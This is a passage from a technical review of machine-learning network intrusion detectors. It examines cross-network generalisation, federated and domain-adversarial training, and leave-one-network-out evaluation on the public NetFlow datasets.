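| ToN-IoT | 92.5 | 93.9 | 11.7 | 94.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 79.0 | 47.2 | 20.2 | 10.3 |
| BoT-IoT | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 44.9 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 62.8 | 49.1 | 35.2 | 25.1 |

Cantone and colleagues mistakenly quote this detector's accuracies on the other three datasets (78.96%, 29.19% and 62.83%) as F1 scores. The mistake matters most for UNSW-NB15, where the real F1 was 10.3%. It also explains most of the apparent disagreement with Layeghy and Portmann, whose detectors scored at most 0.4% on the same pair of datasets.

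Across all 12 transfers between the four networks, the detectors flagged an average of 36% of attacks and 27% of benign flows, so they were only slightly better than guessing.

Popoola and colleagues then trained federated detectors on all four networks. The next table compares plain federated averaging with a method called Fed+. Each cell gives recall and then the false positive rate, in percent.

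| Tested on | Trained on that network only | Federated averaging | Fed+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT | 93.9 / 11.7 | 67.7 / 29.1 | 99.1 / 5.4 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 77.0 / 0.2 | 66.0 / 21.2 | 96.9 / 0.3 |
| BoT-IoT | 99.9 / 17.4 | 73.9 / 4.1 | 99.98 / 3.9 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.2 / 0.1 | 84.0 / 31.6 | 96.3 / 0.04 |

The design of Fed+ makes its apparent success at shared training doubtful. Federated averaging forces every site to use the same parameters, whereas Fed+ gives each site its own and only penalises them for being far from a common centre. The paper says all sites receive a single global model, but in its algorithm each site continues from its own parameters in every round. If the scores come from those separate models, they measure four local detectors that influenced each other rather than a single shared one.

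The amount of training also differed. The local detectors made ten passes through their data, while each site in the Fed+ procedure made ten passes in each of nine rounds. The extra training might explain some or all of the improvement.

Federated averaging did require one shared detector, and that detector had lower recall on every network than the locally trained one. The four networks may conflict, or averaging itself may have lowered recall, since it did worse than pooling on UNSW-NB15 in the two-network experiment. A detector trained on the pooled data from all four networks would help settle this, but Popoola and colleagues did not train one.

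Bertoli and colleagues combined an autoencoder, which flags flows that it reconstructs badly, with an energy flow classifier, which learns from benign flows and scores how unusual each new flow is. The autoencoder received the classifier's prediction as an extra feature. The table compares average F1 scores over the four networks.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Flagging every flow | 0.52 |
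| Energy flow classifier trained on another network | 0.52 |
| Energy flow classifier trained on the test network | 0.77 |
| Federated autoencoder | 0.51 |
| Federated autoencoder with the energy flow classifier | 0.77 |
| The same, with a second threshold set from attack flows | 0.84 |

Bertoli and colleagues conclude that their method generalises between networks. But the federated autoencoder alone scored no better than flagging all traffic, and the combined detector only matched the energy flow classifier trained locally. They appear to have trained that classifier separately on each dataset, so the shared model received a local detector's output. Each site also set its own thresholds, and the version that scored 0.84 needed labelled attacks from every site.

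Their error analysis also shows that mistakes are hard to attribute to the network. On ToN-IoT, 71% of the errors were missed scanning attacks, and the researchers ask whether vulnerability scanners might look benign in flow records. On UNSW-NB15, 99% of the errors were false alarms. Most of these came from addresses that the testbed was designed to use only for attacks, so some of the alarms may have been correct.

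### Hiding the network of origin

A pooled detector has to recognise the networks to apply a separate rule to each, so some researchers try to prevent it from telling them apart. Removing addresses and ports is only a first step. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* cites a study by Bilal and colleagues that left out both and still found losses of up to 30 points of macro-F1 between industrial datasets.

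*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) proposes a method that acts on a neural network's internal features, the numbers it computes from a flow before it decides on a label. The model has three parts. A feature extractor converts each flow into internal features, a label predictor uses them to predict attack or benign, and an origin classifier uses them to guess which network the flow came from. Training requires *n* labelled flows from the source network and *m* unlabelled flows from the target. The objective is

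*E* = (1/*n*) Σ *L*_label − α × [ (1/*n*) Σ *L*_origin over source flows + (1/*m*) Σ *L*_origin over target flows ]

*L*_label is the penalty for a wrong label, *L*_origin is the penalty for a wrong guess about the origin, and α sets how much the origin penalty counts. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label predictor to make *E* small, and the origin classifier to make *E* large. The origin classifier therefore gets better at identifying which network an example came from, while the feature extractor learns features that make this harder.

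The method does this in a single training process. A neural network trains by passing information about its errors backwards through its layers, which determines how each layer changes. The method reverses the sign of this information between the origin classifier and the feature extractor, so a change that would help the classifier recognise which network a flow came from becomes a change that hinders it. If the internal features contain no information about the origin, the classifier can do no better than give each network a probability of one half, and *L*_origin is then ln 2, or about 0.69 per flow.

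When several training networks have labels, the origin classifier can distinguish among all of them, and the first term can include labels from each. The resulting features are called domain-invariant.

The method follows from the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, in which the target error is at most the source error plus half the divergence *d* plus λ. Training reduces the source error through the first term of *E* and the divergence through the second. No term in *E* controls λ, which changes when the detector can use only the internal features.

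### When invariance makes the target error worse

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises from its lowest possible value to its highest. Let each flow have one feature, *x*.

| | Values of *x* | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Source | evenly spread from −1 to 0 | *x* above −0.5 |
| Target | evenly spread from 1 to 2 | *x* below 1.5 |

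Flagging every flow with a value between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either network, so λ is zero. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both sets evenly from 0 to 1, so the feature can no longer be used to tell the networks apart. But attacks are now in the upper half of the range on the source and the lower half on the target. Any label a detector gives to a value is therefore right on one network and wrong on the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1, and a detector with no errors on the source gets every target flow wrong.

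A researcher could make this change to the values by accident, because rescaling each network's features to run from 0 to 1 would have the same effect. This rescaling is routine, and Sarhan et al. and Bertoli et al. both used it.

In that example, half of the flows on each network are attacks. When the share of attacks differs between networks, complete invariance makes errors unavoidable. Suppose 20% of source flows and 1% of target flows are attacks. If the internal features have the same distribution on both networks, the detector must flag the same fraction of flows on both. A detector that is perfect on the source flags 20%, so at least 19% of all flows on the target are false alarms. If it flags fewer, it misses attacks on the source. The error rates on the two networks add up to at least 19%.

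Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers features that hide the origin only partly:

*eₛ* + *eₜ* ≥ ½ (*J*_labels − *J*_features)²

*J* is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *J*_labels compares the attack shares on the two networks, and *J*_features compares the internal features. The result holds when *J*_labels is at least as large as *J*_features. With attack shares of 20% and 1% and complete invariance, it gives a minimum of 0.04, much weaker than the 0.19 from simple counting. But it shows that, for fixed attack shares, the minimum rises as the features contain less information about which network the data came from.

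They saw a similar pattern when they trained domain-adversarial networks to recognise handwritten and photographed digits, using three datasets with different proportions of each digit. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which combine invariant features with low source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ between source and target.

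This is a serious problem for intrusion detection because attack shares range from 4% to 99.6% across the four NetFlow datasets and change from day to day on a real network. When all the training networks have labels, a partial solution is to match the features of benign flows across networks and, separately, those of attacks. The detector can then keep features that vary with the attack share. Doing the same for an unlabelled target would first require estimating its attack share, which depends on assumptions that the target's traffic alone cannot confirm.

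These results are weak evidence about whether every network is unique. In the one-feature example, a perfect shared detector existed until the transformation removed the information it needed. So if a domain-invariant detector fails, researchers should also test a pooled detector with the original features before concluding that the networks conflict.

### Leaving one network out

Cantone and colleagues make the most important objection to the federated studies, which is that Sarhan, Popoola, Bertoli and their colleagues tested their detectors only on networks that had supplied training data. The scores therefore measure how well a detector works at sites that helped to train it, but a company that buys a finished detector needs to know how well it will work at a site that did not.

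A leave-one-network-out test measures this. With *K* networks, researchers do the following for each network in turn:

1. Set aside all of its data.
2. Train a detector on the other *K* − 1 networks.
3. Choose its features, settings and threshold using only those networks.
4. Test it on the network they set aside.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If researchers rescale features with the left-out network's minimum and maximum, or set the threshold from its benign traffic, they have used local data. An operator could reasonably do both after installing a detector, but researchers who do either should report the result separately, as the performance of a shared detector with local calibration.

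Zoppi and colleagues ran something close to this test with their general detectors, which did far worse than local ones. But each general detector was trained on only three datasets, and one of the four datasets contains traffic from Android malware, which may have little in common with attacks on servers.

Even a perfect leave-one-out test on the public datasets would have limited value. UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT all come from the same research group, so leaving out one of them keeps the other two in the training data. Researchers could leave out all the datasets from one group together, but that would give them only two groups to test.

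The most informative version would also vary the number of training networks while keeping the total number of flows fixed. Suppose recall on unseen networks, at a fixed false positive rate, rose from 30% with one training network to 50% with five and 70% with twenty. That would suggest earlier detectors failed because their training data lacked variety, which would be evidence against the strong reading. If recall stayed at 30% while local detectors reached 90%, the strong reading would be much more plausible.

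### Evidence from real homes and computers

*Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (Pashamokhtari, 2023), a doctoral thesis, studied the related problem of recognising types of household device, such as cameras, from their traffic. It analysed more than six million flow records from real networks in 12 homes. Models trained in one home did worse in other homes, and got worse over time in their own. The thesis gives software updates, different settings, users' habits and the mix of connected devices as possible reasons.

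This supports the weak reading, that good results on one network do not guarantee good results on another. Since these were ordinary homes, the drop cannot be due to a testbed's scripted users or staged attacks. But recognising a camera is a different task from recognising an attack, and even if models trained on a single home fail elsewhere, a model trained on many homes might not.

Pashamokhtari also compares one global model for all homes with a separate model for each, and proposes a method for homes that supplied no training data. The method chooses one of the existing models for the new home based on the distribution of their scores. A security company could do the same with detectors, offering each customer the one trained on the most similar network. This would need no labels from the customer, but the company could not tell from traffic alone that the customer had a different policy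 on, say, remote-control software.

Kaya and colleagues' malware detectors are a larger example of pooled training on real systems, although they monitor programs instead of network traffic. They caught far more malware on endpoints after training on data from many users' computers than after training on data from a sandbox. The two training sets differed in more than variety, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Even the better detectors missed about half of the malware.

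### Learning from unlabelled traffic

Labelled attacks are scarce, so a traffic foundation model first trains on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, which is plentiful. It may learn, for example, by predicting hidden parts of a packet or flow. Researchers then adapt the model to a particular task, such as intrusion detection, with a smaller labelled dataset. Large language models similarly learn from text before developers train them for specific uses.

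Training on traffic from thousands of networks could help a model detect intrusions on unfamiliar ones, mainly because fewer applications and connection types would be new to it, which might reduce false alarms. However, the model can learn to predict the hidden part of a scan without learning whether the person running it had permission, so each site would still have to supply its list of authorised scanners.

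A fair test must exclude the left-out network from both stages of training. If a model processed CIC-IDS2017 packets while learning to predict traffic, testing it on CIC-IDS2017 would not show how it performs on an unseen network, even if it never received the labels. The test also needs a comparison model of the same design that skips the first stage and trains only on the labelled data. If both models do equally well on the left-out network, the extra traffic has not helped. If the foundation model does much better, some of what it learned from other networks must also hold on the new one, and a shared detector could use it there.
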